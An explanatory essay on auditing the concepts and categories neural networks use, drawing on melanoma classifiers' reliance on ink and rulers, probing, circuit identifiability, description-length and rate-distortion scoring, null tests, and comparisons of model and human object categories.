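# How to audit the concepts and categories an AI system uses

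## What an audit of a model's concepts has to establish

A neural network learns from examples how to sort its inputs, and nobody writes down the rules it learns. An audit of the network's concepts is an attempt to work out those rules after training. The auditor looks for properties of the input that can be detected inside the network, checks which of them change the network's answers, and tries to judge whether the list is missing something important. People do these audits because a network can do well on a test by following cues that stop working in another hospital or another year, and nobody can tell from the test score whether it has done so.

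Skin-cancer detection is a well-documented case. Dermatologists photograph moles through a dermatoscope, a magnifier with its own light, and a classifier estimates the probability of melanoma from each photograph. *Skin Deep Unlearning*, a paper on removing the influence of artefacts from melanoma classifiers, points out that some dermatologists draw on the skin to mark a lesion or lay a ruler next to it to show scale. If they do this mostly for the moles that worry them, ink and rulers will appear more often with melanoma in the training photographs, and the classifier can reduce its training errors by responding to the ink and rulers.

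*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested a network approved as a medical device in Europe. The researchers photographed 130 lesions (107 benign moles and 23 melanomas) with and without violet surgical ink. The ink lowered the network's specificity, the share of benign moles it correctly clears, from 84.1% to 45.8%, raising false alarms from 17 to 58. The network missed one melanoma without ink and none with it, so counting only missed cancers would have made the ink look like a slight improvement. Cropping the marked photographs to the lesion reduced false alarms to three, fewer than the 17 on the unmarked, uncropped photographs. Something else at the edges of the pictures may also have been raising the network's scores.

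Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021), in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, did the same for rulers. They digitally pasted each of six scale bars from different manufacturers onto photographs of 130 lesions and compared each version with the photographs without a bar. Four of the bars cut specificity from 87.9% to between 43.9% and zero, at which point the network called all 107 benign moles melanomas. The other two made no significant difference.

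### Layers, activations, directions and concepts

A network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it, transforms it and passes the result on. The list a layer produces for one photograph is the activation at that layer, and each neuron in the layer contributes one number to it.

Suppose the list has *p* numbers and call it **h**. The photograph is then a point in a space with *p* dimensions, and a direction is an arrow **v** in that space. The weighted sum **h**·**v** = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … + hₚvₚ measures how far the photograph lies along the arrow. If photographs with rulers lie further along some arrow than photographs without them, an auditor can take that arrow to stand for "shows a ruler".

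A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so looking for a ruler neuron, though simpler, may not isolate the ruler. One neuron might respond to rulers, body hair and the dark corners of the picture. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) give the usual hypothesis that a network can store more concepts than it has neurons by letting the concepts overlap. A direction draws on many neurons at once, so it has a better chance of isolating the ruler, though nothing guarantees that it will.

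A concept is a property, such as "shows a ruler" or "has an irregular border", that sorts inputs or internal states. The things it groups together form a category. To audit for a concept, someone has to turn it into data, for example by labelling each photograph in a set 1 if it shows a ruler and 0 if it doesn't. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a statistical method for auditing many concepts together, calls these labelled photographs the auditing dataset and keeps them separate from the photographs used in training. The choice of photographs strongly affects what the audit finds.

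### Three questions about a ruler

A concept is decodable from a layer if an auditor can predict it from the activations there. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the auditor's label from those activations. If a probe accurately detects rulers in new photographs, the layer carries information from which one can guess whether a ruler is present. This doesn't show that the network uses that information. The ruler is in the pixels, so the early layers almost inevitably carry information about it, whatever the network does later. Rane and colleagues inserted a microscope-lens artefact into skin photographs and found that it showed up in the early layers of a network that had not been trained on it, but the later layers filtered it out.

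The auditing dataset can also make a layer seem to encode a ruler concept when it doesn't. Suppose the dataset has photographs of 100 melanomas, 80 with a ruler, and 100 benign moles, 20 with a ruler, and the layer encodes only the diagnosis. A probe on this layer can predict "ruler" for every melanoma and "no ruler" for every mole, and it will be right for 160 of the 200 photographs. This 80% accuracy comes entirely from the correlation between rulers and melanomas in the auditor's photographs, though it looks like good evidence of a ruler concept. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, therefore advises using probes only to suggest hypotheses, which other tests then have to confirm.

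To test whether the output relies on the ruler, the auditor has to change the ruler, leave everything else alone and see whether the score changes. If *f*(*x*) is the network's melanoma score for photograph *x*, the auditor measures *f*(*x* with ruler) − *f*(*x* without ruler), averaged over many lesions. The ink and scale-bar studies compared photographs of the same lesions in this way, without looking inside the network. Their weakness is that it is hard to change only one thing, since a pasted bar also covers some skin and changes the overall brightness. More elaborate edits have the same problem on a larger scale. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to increase one skin feature at a time and found that other features increased too.

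A concept can be decodable from a network that doesn't rely on it, as the microscope artefact shows. A network can also rely on a concept that a probe misses. Most probes are linear, so they look for a single direction. If a network represents the ruler nonlinearly, in a way that no single direction captures, the probe might find little even though the pasted bar still changes the diagnosis.

An audit has to establish whether its list of concepts is complete. If an auditor tests for ink, rulers, plasters and hair and finds that the network relies on none of them, it may still rely on something that nobody thought to list. Rahman and colleagues describe an audit by DeGrave and others in which five dermatology classifiers used the pigmentation of the lesion, as dermatologists do, but also the texture of the background skin and the colour balance of the photograph. An auditor who is thinking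 about objects in the picture would probably leave out colour balance.

An auditor can partially check a list of concepts by measuring how much of the variation in the activations or the output the concepts together fail to explain. Rane and colleagues did this for a network that estimates a person's age from a brain scan. Thirty concepts plus the person's real age left about 22% of the variation in the network's estimates unexplained. Such a remainder is a warning that a concept may be missing, but it may also come from a listed concept that the network encodes nonlinearly, and their method does not distinguish the two. The unexplained share of a layer's activations is even harder to interpret, because activations can vary a great deal without affecting the output, and a small unexplained part may still determine the diagnosis.

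### The auditor's categories and the model's

An auditor would call all six scale bars "rulers", but the network did not respond to them all in the same way. Two bars left specificity roughly unchanged, while one drastically reduced it. With only 107 moles, the test could have missed a weak response to the two milder bars, but the differences are too large to suggest that the network has a single category matching the human one. It may respond to the spacing of the tick marks, a colour, or how much of the picture the bar fills. An auditor who reports that "the model relies on rulers" is therefore roughly right, but would mispredict the model's behaviour for some rulers and quite possibly for some things that are not rulers.

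In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, so they expect a mismatch to be normal, even where a human word seems to fit. One of their examples is a single unit in a language model that tracked whether a text was favourable or unfavourable. Researchers named it the "sentiment neuron", which makes it easy to assume that it tracks what people mean by sentiment. Hewitt and his co-authors would give it a new word instead, to guard against researchers finding the human-like concepts they hoped to find.

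Hewitt and colleagues cite some evidence for their premise. Schut and others extracted patterns of play from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, chose those that were new to human players, and taught them to four top grandmasters. So people can learn a machine concept that has no human name. One could object that existing words are enough if one strings enough of them together ("evenly spaced dark ticks near the edge of the picture"). Hewitt and colleagues largely grant this but reply that long descriptions are too clumsy to think with. For an audit, the objection seems stronger than that reply allows, because a clumsy description that correctly picks out the four harmful scale bars is more useful than a neat word that does not.

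### Confirming a concept and discovering one

An auditor can look for a model's concepts in two ways, and Sharkey and colleagues organise much of their review around them. The first is confirmation, in which the auditor starts from a named concept and searches the network for whatever corresponds to it, as in probing for rulers. This can only find concepts that somebody has already defined well enough to label. The second is discovery, in which the auditor breaks the network into parts and then investigates what each part responds to. This can reveal concepts that nobody had in mind.

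Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) combine the two in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*. For each neuron, they collect the pieces of images that activate it most strongly. They then use a second model, which places images and text in a common space, to compare these pieces with the auditor's written descriptions of valid and spurious concepts. Neurons that match neither are classed as unexpected, and a person inspects them. In a network that classifies everyday photographs, the unexpected neurons for the class "ox" responded to Indian people, palm trees and watermarks, all of which tend to appear with oxen in the training data.

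They then tested reliance with generated pictures that contained no ox. Pictures with only a person, only a palm tree or only a cart got scores that were easy to distinguish from those of real oxen. When all three appeared in one picture, "ox" was among the network's top five guesses more than half the time. An auditor who tested the concepts one by one would have concluded that each was nearly harmless.

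Discovery has also found the ruler. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) searched a melanoma network for groups of neurons that behave unlike the rest, and the search turned up rulers and hair, which nobody had specified in advance. The same kind of search did not clearly flag a timestamp that the researchers had added to another set of medical images, or static noise in heart recordings, although a different method in the paper did detect the noise. The findings therefore depend a good deal on the search method. The auditor also has to label each finding, which brings back the problem of the auditor's vocabulary, and then test whether the model's output relies on what was found.

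### Why every audit simplifies

A network's weights and the arithmetic it performs on each input already describe it completely and exactly. Hewitt and colleagues observe that nobody counts this as understanding, and they compare it with the wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans*, which biologists have mapped in full without learning how the worm works. The description "the network detects melanoma" is easy to grasp but useless for finding out whether the network relies on rulers in the images. An auditor therefore uses a description of intermediate detail to stand in for the network, such as a direction, a list of concepts, a short formula, or a paragraph of text.

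For the ruler, one such description would be

score ≈ lesion score + *b* × ruler,

where "ruler" is 1 or 0 and *b* is the amount that a ruler adds. Its simplicity, meaning how little it takes to state, is considerable: beyond the lesion score it needs one number. Its adequacy is how well it serves to answer the audit's questions, including on inputs that the auditor did not use to fit it, and there it does badly, since a single *b* cannot be right for both a harmless bar and a disastrous one. Giving each of the six bars its own number repairs that and says nothing about a bar from a seventh manufacturer. A description in terms of tick spacing, if spacing were the real cause, might cover the seventh bar with a single number again. If spacing only happened to fit the first six, it would fail on the seventh, and the auditor would have had no warning. Researchers have formal ways of scoring this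 trade between simplicity and adequacy, but how much adequacy is enough depends on what somebody wants to decide.

Medical researchers run such audits on networks that diagnose disease or search scans for signs of it. They use the results to decide whether to trust a network, whether an apparent sign of disease actually reflects something else, such as the patient's sex, and which images not to give the network. Winkler and colleagues, for example, advise against images with scale bars unless some countermeasure is in place.

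AI laboratories audit their own language models, and researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind contributed to the review by Sharkey and colleagues. The review's goals for this work include editing a model's internals and monitoring it for signs of dangerous reasoning, so the results are relevant to whether a model needs closer monitoring or further training.

Outside evaluators such as Apollo Research, which compiled the review, have to decide whether a developer's claims about a model are correct.

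These decisions call for different evidence. A laboratory that only wants an alarm needs the concept to be decodable and the correlation behind the probe to hold when the model is in use. A clinic deciding whether to ban rulers needs to know whether the model relies on them, and pasting scale bars into images provides most of that evidence. Someone who wants to announce a new sign of disease in brain scans has the hardest task, because they must show that nothing else explains the network's success, which requires a complete list of alternative explanations.

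## Choosing a description that is simple enough and good enough

### Forms a description can take

An auditor can describe a network in several ways, and each can express some findings and not others. The simplest description is a partition, which sorts inputs into groups and treats all the inputs in a group alike. For the melanoma network, the auditor could group photographs by the scale bar they show and record the false-alarm rate for each group. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) applies ideas from the philosophy of science to research on the inner workings of networks, and calls this kind of clustering primitive because it compresses the network's behaviour and makes predictions that can fail, but gives no causes.

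A set of directions can describe a layer, with one direction for rulers and another for ink, for example. A sparse dictionary is also a set of directions, usually far more than the layer has dimensions, and it rebuilds each activation from only a few of them. A causal graph has a handful of variables connected by arrows, such as "ruler → suspicion → melanoma score", plus a map from each variable to the neurons that carry it. It predicts the effect of changing a variable. Researchers often look for the graph inside a circuit, a small part of the network that can do the task by itself. A description can also be text, such as "responds to evenly spaced dark ticks". Text is the easiest form to read but the hardest to score, because someone must first turn it into predictions.

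### Questions, allowed descriptions and errors

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a way to score all of these on the same terms. The auditor chooses the questions that the description should answer and how much each one counts (written *μ*), the set of descriptions allowed (*E*), and a measure of how wrong an answer is (*D*). The expected error of a description *e* is then

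*L*(*e*) = average, over questions *q* drawn from *μ*, of *D*(the network's answer to *q*, the answer *e* gives to *q*).

The residual error is the lowest expected error that any description in *E* achieves. If it is high, the auditor is searching the wrong kind of descriptions, and searching longer won't help.

Suppose that six scale bars raise a network's melanoma score by 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3 points (invented numbers). The auditor asks about each bar equally often, measures squared error, and allows only descriptions that predict the same increase *b* for every bar. The best choice is *b* = 2, which leaves an expected residual error of (4 + 4 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/6 = 2, so the auditor should allow a richer description. But if the clinic uses only the four bars that raise the score and the auditor asks only about those, *b* = 3 fits perfectly.

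The weights in *μ* can matter as much as the questions. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026), a report on testing AI systems such as obstacle detectors for trains, gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94% accuracy, and a tester with the numbers reversed measures 86%. Neither tester made a mistake, but a German customer should expect 90.7%, which is the accuracy when cats and dogs appear in the ratio in which Germans keep them.

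Several familiar scores are special cases of *L*. One is a probe's error rate, where the questions are labelled inputs and the allowed descriptions are linear classifiers. Another comes from interchange interventions, in which the auditor swaps activations between two inputs and checks whether the network gives the output that a causal graph predicts. The share of correct predictions, called interchange-intervention accuracy, equals 1 − *L* if every swap counts equally and a wrong prediction has an error of 1.

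*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways in which an audit can go wrong:

- **Estimation error.** The result would change with another sample of photographs or another random seed, or the auditor ran many comparisons and did not correct for them.
- **Misspecification.** Even the best allowed description fits badly, as with the single number for six bars.
- **Non-identifiability.** Several incompatible descriptions fit equally well.
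- **Mismatch between measurement and claim.** The auditor measures one thing and reports another, for example by presenting a probe's accuracy as evidence that the network uses rulers.

Collecting more photographs of the same kind reduces estimation error and does nothing for the other three.

### Counting bits

A more detailed description nearly always fits better, so the auditor needs a way to penalize extra detail. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare three measures of simplicity. Parsimony is the number of entities in the description, which is easy to count, but a single tick mark and an entire sub-network can each count as one entity. Conciseness is the number of bits needed to write the description. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that can generate the description, which nobody can compute in general.

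Minimum description length measures both simplicity and error in bits. The auditor counts the bits in each description, adds the bits needed to correct its errors, and picks the description with the smallest total. Suppose a short rule predicts how a network classifies 1,000 photographs, with 20 exceptions. Identifying one photograph takes about 10 bits, so listing the exceptions takes about 200. A clause such as "unless the ticks are pale" that adds 60 bits to the rule but removes 15 exceptions saves about 150 bits, so it is worth including. A clause that adds 30 bits and removes one exception saves only about 10, so the auditor should leave it out and list the exception.

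Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, use this idea to choose between sparse dictionaries. They imagine communicating a network's activations to a friend by sending the dictionary once and then, for each activation, which entries are active and how strongly. They fix the acceptable error in advance, so they don't count bits for the errors. With enough data, nearly all the bits describe the activations rather than the dictionary. With *k* active entries out of *n*, and 7 bits for the strength of each active entry, one activation takes at most about *k* × (7 + log₂ *n*) bits.

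For GPT-2, an early language model, a dictionary of 25,000 entries with 65 active at a time can describe a layer's activations in about 1,405 bits per token (a word or part of a word). Sending the layer's 768 raw numbers takes 5,376. An extreme dictionary could have a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, with only one active at a time. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for this dictionary, but they seem to have multiplied two numbers that their formula adds, and the formula gives about 2,006. The ordinary dictionary's message is still the shortest, though by much less, and it loses 7% of the variation in the activations while the other two messages lose nothing. But the totals leave out the bits needed to send the dictionary itself. That is reasonable for 25,000 entries that will be reused many times, though it makes the description using the extreme dictionary look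 far shorter than it is.

Researchers often judge dictionaries by how few entries are active at a time. This is a form of parsimony, but it can lead to a different list of concepts than counting bits does. In a toy case like one in the same paper, 10% of photographs show a ruler and 10% show ink. The auditor can use two entries, "ruler" and "ink", or three, "ruler only", "ink only" and "both". The three-entry dictionary always has fewer entries active on average, because a photograph with both needs one entry instead of two. The bit count depends on how often the ruler and ink coincide. If they coincide by chance, in 1% of photographs, and each entry is coded separately, two entries take 0.94 bits per photograph and three take 0.95, so the third entry is slightly wasteful. If they coincide in 8%, two entries still take 0.94 bits but three take 0.69, so a separate entry for "both" is worthwhile.

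Ayonrinde and his co-authors also trained dictionaries on handwritten digits and compared the ones that had equal error. The entries in the dictionary with the shortest description looked like pen strokes. Dictionaries with more active entries had dots and small fragments, and those with fewer had entries resembling whole digits from the training set. Most people would have hoped for strokes, since they can be combined into many digits. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one simple dataset, and the researchers judged the entries by eye.

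### How many groups there are

Rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon developed for compressing signals, leaves simplicity and error in separate units and has the user set the exchange rate. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, adapt it to score ways of sorting items into groups. The best grouping minimises

*I*(*X*;*C*) + *β* × distortion.

*I*(*X*;*C*) is the number of bits one learns about an item's identity from knowing its group. For *N* items in groups of sizes *n*₁, *n*₂ and so on, it equals log₂ *N* − (1/*N*) × (*n*₁ log₂ *n*₁ + *n*₂ log₂ *n*₂ + …). The distortion is the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its group.

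Eight items lie at positions 0, 1, 2, 3, 10, 11, 12 and 13 on a line. If they form one group, naming an item's group takes 0 bits, but the centre is at 6.5 and the distortion, the average squared distance from an item to its group's centre, is 26.25. If they are split down the middle into two groups, naming an item's group takes 1 bit. The left group's centre is then 1.5, and its squared distances are 2.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 2.25. The right group has the same squared distances from its own centre, so the distortion drops to 1.25.

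| Grouping | Bits | Distortion | Total at *β* = 0.5 | Total at *β* = 1 | Total at *β* = 2 | Total at *β* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One group of eight | 0 | 26.25 | 13.13 | 26.25 | 52.50 | 131.25 |
| Two groups of four | 1 | 1.25 | 1.63 | 2.25 | 3.50 | 7.25 |
| Four pairs | 2 | 0.25 | 2.13 | 2.25 | 2.50 | 3.25 |
| Eight single items | 3 | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

One group is best if *β* is below 0.04, two groups are best from 0.04 to 1, and four pairs are best from 1 to 4. Above 4, it is best to leave every item by itself. So these items contain one, two, four or eight "concepts", depending on how much weight the auditor gives to distortion.

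The weight also depends on the units. If the auditor measured positions in half-units, every distance would double, every distortion would quadruple, and two groups would tie with four pairs at *β* = 0.25. Reporting only the winner at one value of *β* therefore hides the auditor's choice of that value, and it is better to report the range over which each grouping wins. In any units, two groups win over a 25-fold range of *β* and four pairs over a fourfold range, which is some reason to think the two groups are the more robust finding.

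Distance may be the wrong thing to preserve, since two activations can be far apart and still lead to the same diagnosis. A related method, the information bottleneck, replaces distortion with a measure of how much information the groups keep about another variable. Shani and colleagues had no such variable for their lists of everyday items, but an auditor can usually use the network's output and group activations by their effect on it.

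### Simple pictures of a smoother network

A description can also be simple because it describes a simpler network than the one under audit. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, study this for saliency maps, which show how strongly a small change to each pixel would change the network's score. The raw maps for many image networks look grainy, so researchers often smooth them, for instance by averaging the maps for many noisy copies of the picture. The smoothed map is easier to read, but it describes a smoothed version of the network.

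Mehrpanah and colleagues measure a map's complexity by its expected frequency, which is higher the more fine detail the map has. The "explanation gap" is the difference in expected frequency between the original network's map and the smoothed network's map. They also trained networks whose units respond more gradually, and the raw maps of these networks had less grain. So at least part of the grain comes from sharp jumps in what the network computes, and an auditor who smooths it away loses information about that computation. The gap measures only one kind of unfaithfulness, because two maps with the same amount of fine detail could highlight different parts of the picture.

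### When several descriptions fit equally well

A task (*μ*, *E*, *D*) is identifiable if exactly one allowed description has the lowest expected error, apart from differences that the auditor has agreed to ignore. Even the task with eight items on a line is not identifiable at *β* = 1. Splitting only the left cluster into pairs, or only the right one, again gives a total of 2.25. These two groupings are mirror images, so the items' positions give no reason to prefer either one.

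Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such ties in a network small enough to search exhaustively. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, outputting 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. When they interpreted the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND and OR, they found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that could carry the intermediate steps. They found 159 matches, including some for each algorithm, all with an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100%.

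As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of algorithm matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the counts, up to about four gates, which fits the researchers' expectation that a network with more tasks uses its neurons more efficiently. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s. Nobody can do this kind of count on a large language model, so it is unclear how bad the problem is there.

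Some of these ties are superficial. In one of their worked examples, "(A or B) and not (A and B)" counts as a different algorithm from "not ((A and B) or not (A or B))". The two match the same neurons, with the meanings of high and low activation swapped, and few auditors would care which one they got. But in the same example, either of two neurons could be matched to "A or B", and this matters a good deal to anyone who wants to edit the network.

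Choosing the smallest circuit does not always break the ties, as a small example in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows. To put the example in terms of rulers, suppose that neurons A and B both switch on when a photograph shows a ruler, and the network raises an alarm if either is on. The auditor considers four circuits (neither neuron, A alone, B alone, or both) and sets any neuron outside the circuit to zero. If the auditor checks only the network's output on ordinary photographs, then A alone, B alone and both together all have zero error. A alone and B alone are the smallest of these, and no rule that treats the two neurons alike can choose between them.

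Both descriptions are also misleading. An auditor who reports that the network detects rulers with neuron A will expect the false alarms to stop when somebody deletes A, and they won't. The auditor has to ask more questions to find the right circuit, such as what happens when A is forced on for a photograph without a ruler. The network raises an alarm, which rules out the circuit with B alone because it predicts none. Forcing B on rules out the circuit with A alone in the same way, so only the circuit with both neurons fits both results. An auditor can't get a unique answer by asking fewer questions, because every description that already fit perfectly will still fit. It was obvious here which neurons to force, but in a large network, finding them takes most of the effort.

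When a network has several routes to an output and any one of them would be enough, as with A and B, its behaviour is overdetermined. This mainly affects methods that delete or swap parts of the network. Probes and dictionaries are affected more by underspecification, which means that the evidence fits several descriptions equally well. If every photograph with a ruler also has ink, a direction for rulers and a direction for ink will fit the labels equally well, however many such photographs the auditor collects. The paper's main remedy for underspecification is to allow fewer descriptions. This produces a single answer, but if the auditor gets it by leaving ink off the list, the answer is an assumption. It would be better to use photographs with a ruler and no ink, when the auditor can get them.

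### Whether simplicity is evidence of truth

Ayonrinde and Jaburi count simplicity among several "explanatory virtues", properties that make an explanation more likely to be true, other things being equal. The three they consider most important are simplicity, fruitfulness (success on data that nobody had when the explanation was devised) and being hard to vary.

They argue for simplicity partly by pointing to what goes wrong without it. Conspiracy theories often account for odd facts and connect them better than the official story does, but they need an enormous number of assumptions to do so, and their believers can always add more when a new fact turns up. Accuracy is not enough either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count a complete account of a network's arithmetic as a bad explanation because it compresses nothing.

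An explanation is hard to vary if small changes make it worse. They borrow an example from the physicist David Deutsch. The Greeks explained winter by the grief of the goddess Demeter, and one could put another goddess in her place without changing a single prediction. The tilt of the Earth's axis leaves no such freedom, and it also correctly predicts that Australia has winter when Greece has summer. Formally, an explanation is hard to vary if it is a local maximum of

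log(probability of the data given the explanation) − complexity of the explanation.

If we measure both terms in bits, this is minimum description length with the sign reversed. But "local" means only that no small edit improves the explanation, and many quite different explanations can meet that condition.

Méloux and colleagues raise roughly this objection in their XOR experiments. They ask whether one should really dismiss a completely different algorithm because it uses one more neuron, and they report that simplicity could not single out one explanation in their networks. Simplicity also depends on vocabulary, at least as Ayonrinde and Jaburi measure it, because they define the length of an explanation relative to a background theory. "Evenly spaced dark ticks near the edge" is a long description in English, but it would be short if dermatologists had a name for the pattern. An auditor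 who finds that familiar human concepts give the simplest description may therefore have learned more about the language than about the network. Coining new words, as Hewitt and colleagues propose, would change which descriptions count as simple.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts using simplicity to limit *E*, or to give simpler descriptions more weight at the start, as long as the auditor reports doing so. That seems right. It makes sense to test simple descriptions first, but a preference for simplicity is only a weak reason to believe one description over another that fits equally well.

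How much ties between descriptions matter depends on what a description is for. Realists hold that a network runs one particular algorithm and that the auditor's job is to find it. Pragmatists want a description that helps people predict or control the network, and they can accept several. Méloux and colleagues mention a precedent for this in physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics describe different underlying entities but predict the same experimental results.

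The paper favors the pragmatist view but responds to both camps. Realists need identifiability because they need evidence that singles out the true algorithm. Pragmatists need controls because a description can appear to do well on a practical benchmark when a random network would have done the same. The example with two ruler neurons suggests that pragmatists often need identifiability too. A or B alone is enough to predict the output for ordinary photographs, but an engineer who wants to remove the response to rulers needs to know about both.

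### Testing against a network with nothing to find

The paper's title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found places in its brain where the signal significantly predicted the emotional situations. The researchers were demonstrating that testing many places without correcting for the number of tests can produce false positives.

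An auditor can repeat the exercise on purpose with a null test, which runs the whole analysis again on a system that lacks the concept, such as the same network with random weights. Researchers have obtained plausible-looking results from random networks with probes, dictionaries and causal models alike, so the precaution is worth taking. The auditor makes *B* random networks, scores the best description of each one in the same way as for the real network, and computes

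*p* = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the real one) / (*B* + 1).

If training had made no difference, the real network would be one more random draw, so with *B* random networks its chance of ranking first would be about 1 in *B* + 1. The smallest possible *p*-value is therefore 1/(*B* + 1), which is 0.048 for 20 random networks and 0.0099 for 100.

A small *p*-value rules out only the alternative that the auditor built. Randomizing the weights in every layer tests whether training matters at all, and randomizing them in one block of layers tests whether that block matters. Shuffling the labels tests whether they have anything to do with the activations. The auditor can also rotate the activation space at random, which scrambles the individual neurons but keeps every direction available. A linear probe would usually do about as well after the rotation, so this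 null is useful for claims about single neurons but of little use for claims about directions. None of these tests can choose between descriptions that do equally well. In the example with two ruler neurons, A alone and B alone could both beat every random network and still be wrong about what happens when somebody deletes a neuron.

An audit that covers many concepts also has the salmon's original problem. An auditor who tests thirty concepts that the network lacks, at the usual threshold of 0.05, should expect one or two of them to pass by luck. The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by thirty, which gives 1/600. With *B* random draws, *p* cannot go below 1/(*B* + 1), so the auditor then needs at least 599 draws for each concept.

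## Comparing a model's categories with human ones

Human categories are an obvious place to start an audit, because people already have names for them and psychologists have spent decades developing methods to measure them. These methods need only answers to questions, so an auditor can use them on a closed model, where outsiders can send questions but cannot see the activations.

The simplest method is to ask whether something belongs to a category ("Is a squash a fruit?"). Another is to ask how good an example it is, say from 1 to 7. In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people's answers are graded, with an orange rated a very typical fruit and a squash a poor example. An auditor can ask a model to rate the same items and check whether its ratings put them in the same order. A close match is limited evidence that the model uses these categories in other tasks, because people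 have written a great deal about typical birds and fruits, and about Rosch's results, and a model trained on that text could be repeating it.

How similar a model's concepts appear to human ones also depends on how the question is asked. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) measured similarity using feature lists, odd-one-out choices and ratings of pairs. Similarities based on a language model's feature lists accounted for 89% of the variation in the distances based on human feature lists, while those based on its pair ratings accounted for only 32%. An auditor who used only one of these two methods would have thought the model's concepts nearly human or rather alien, depending on the method.

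*The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure* (2026) found similar differences when comparing networks of words linked by free association, by definition and by category relations such as opposites. In the human data, merging any two networks lost structure, but in some language models the associations and category relations merged with little loss. One reason was that when asked for the opposite of a word that has none, the models tended to give an associated word such as "table", while people gave nothing. This may reflect a tendency to fill in blanks more than a different way of categorizing things.

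### A map fitted to odd-one-out choices

In the odd-one-out task, a person or a model sees three things and picks the one least like the other two. *VICE* (2022) gives the example of a suit, a flamingo and a car. The task doesn't require anyone to name a category or use a rating scale. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), an early account of the method, points out that the third object sets the context for comparing the other two. Tomato goes with milk if the third object is a table, but perhaps not if it is wine.

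Researchers turn the choices into a map by giving each object a short list of weights, none of them negative. If **x**ᵢ is the list for object *i*, the predicted probability that someone pairs *i* with *j* and leaves out *k* is

*P* = exp(**x**ᵢ·**x**ⱼ) / [exp(**x**ᵢ·**x**ⱼ) + exp(**x**ᵢ·**x**ₖ) + exp(**x**ⱼ·**x**ₖ)].

Suppose the map has two dimensions, "food" and "drink", and the weights (invented here) are (2, 0) for tomato, (1, 2) for milk, (1, 2) for wine and (0, 0) for table. The dot product of tomato and milk is 2, and both of their dot products with table are 0, so the probability of pairing tomato with milk is e²/(e² + 2), or 79%. If wine replaces table, the dot product of milk and wine is 5, and the probability of pairing tomato with milk falls to 5%, although their weights haven't changed.

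To fit the map, a computer starts from random weights and adjusts them to minimise

−(sum of log *P* for the pairs actually chosen) + *λ* × (sum of all weights).

The second term pushes weights towards zero, so each object ends up with only a few large ones. The researcher chooses *λ* to set how much error to accept for a simpler map.

*Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024) applied this to two models from 2023, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0. The study used 1,854 everyday objects, which can form 1.06 billion triples, and collected about 4.7 million choices from each model. An earlier project had collected the same number from 12,340 people. The people and Gemini saw photographs, while ChatGPT-3.5 read the objects' names and short definitions. Du and colleagues kept 66 dimensions for each model to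 match the number the earlier project had found for people.

They then tested the maps on choices they had not used for fitting. No map can predict every choice, because people disagree and a model does not always repeat its answer, so they estimated the highest accuracy each map could reach.

| Who made the choices | Accuracy of the map | Ceiling | Share of ceiling | Share of ceiling, counted from chance |
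|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 56.7% | 65.1% | 87% | 74% |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 63.4% | 73.8% | 86% | 74% |
| People | 64.1% | 67.2% | 95% | 91% |

Guessing is right a third of the time, which is about half of each ceiling. The last column, calculated from the same figures, shows only the improvement over guessing. By that measure, the two models' maps miss about a quarter of what was predictable in the models' choices.

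Most of the dimensions were easy to label. Both models and the people had dimensions for animals, food and electronics, and Du and colleagues count 38 of the 66 as shared by all three. But they count two dimensions as shared if their correlation is above 0.2, and at 0.2 one accounts for only 4% of the variation in the other. At a threshold of 0.4, ChatGPT has 31 dimensions that match a human one and Gemini has 42.

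Only people had dimensions for red, white and tubular things, while the models had separate dimensions for headwear and frozen treats. The missing colours are weak evidence about ChatGPT-3.5's categories, because it was given only definitions. Gemini saw the photographs and still had no dimension for red or black, so its difference from people is more likely to be real.

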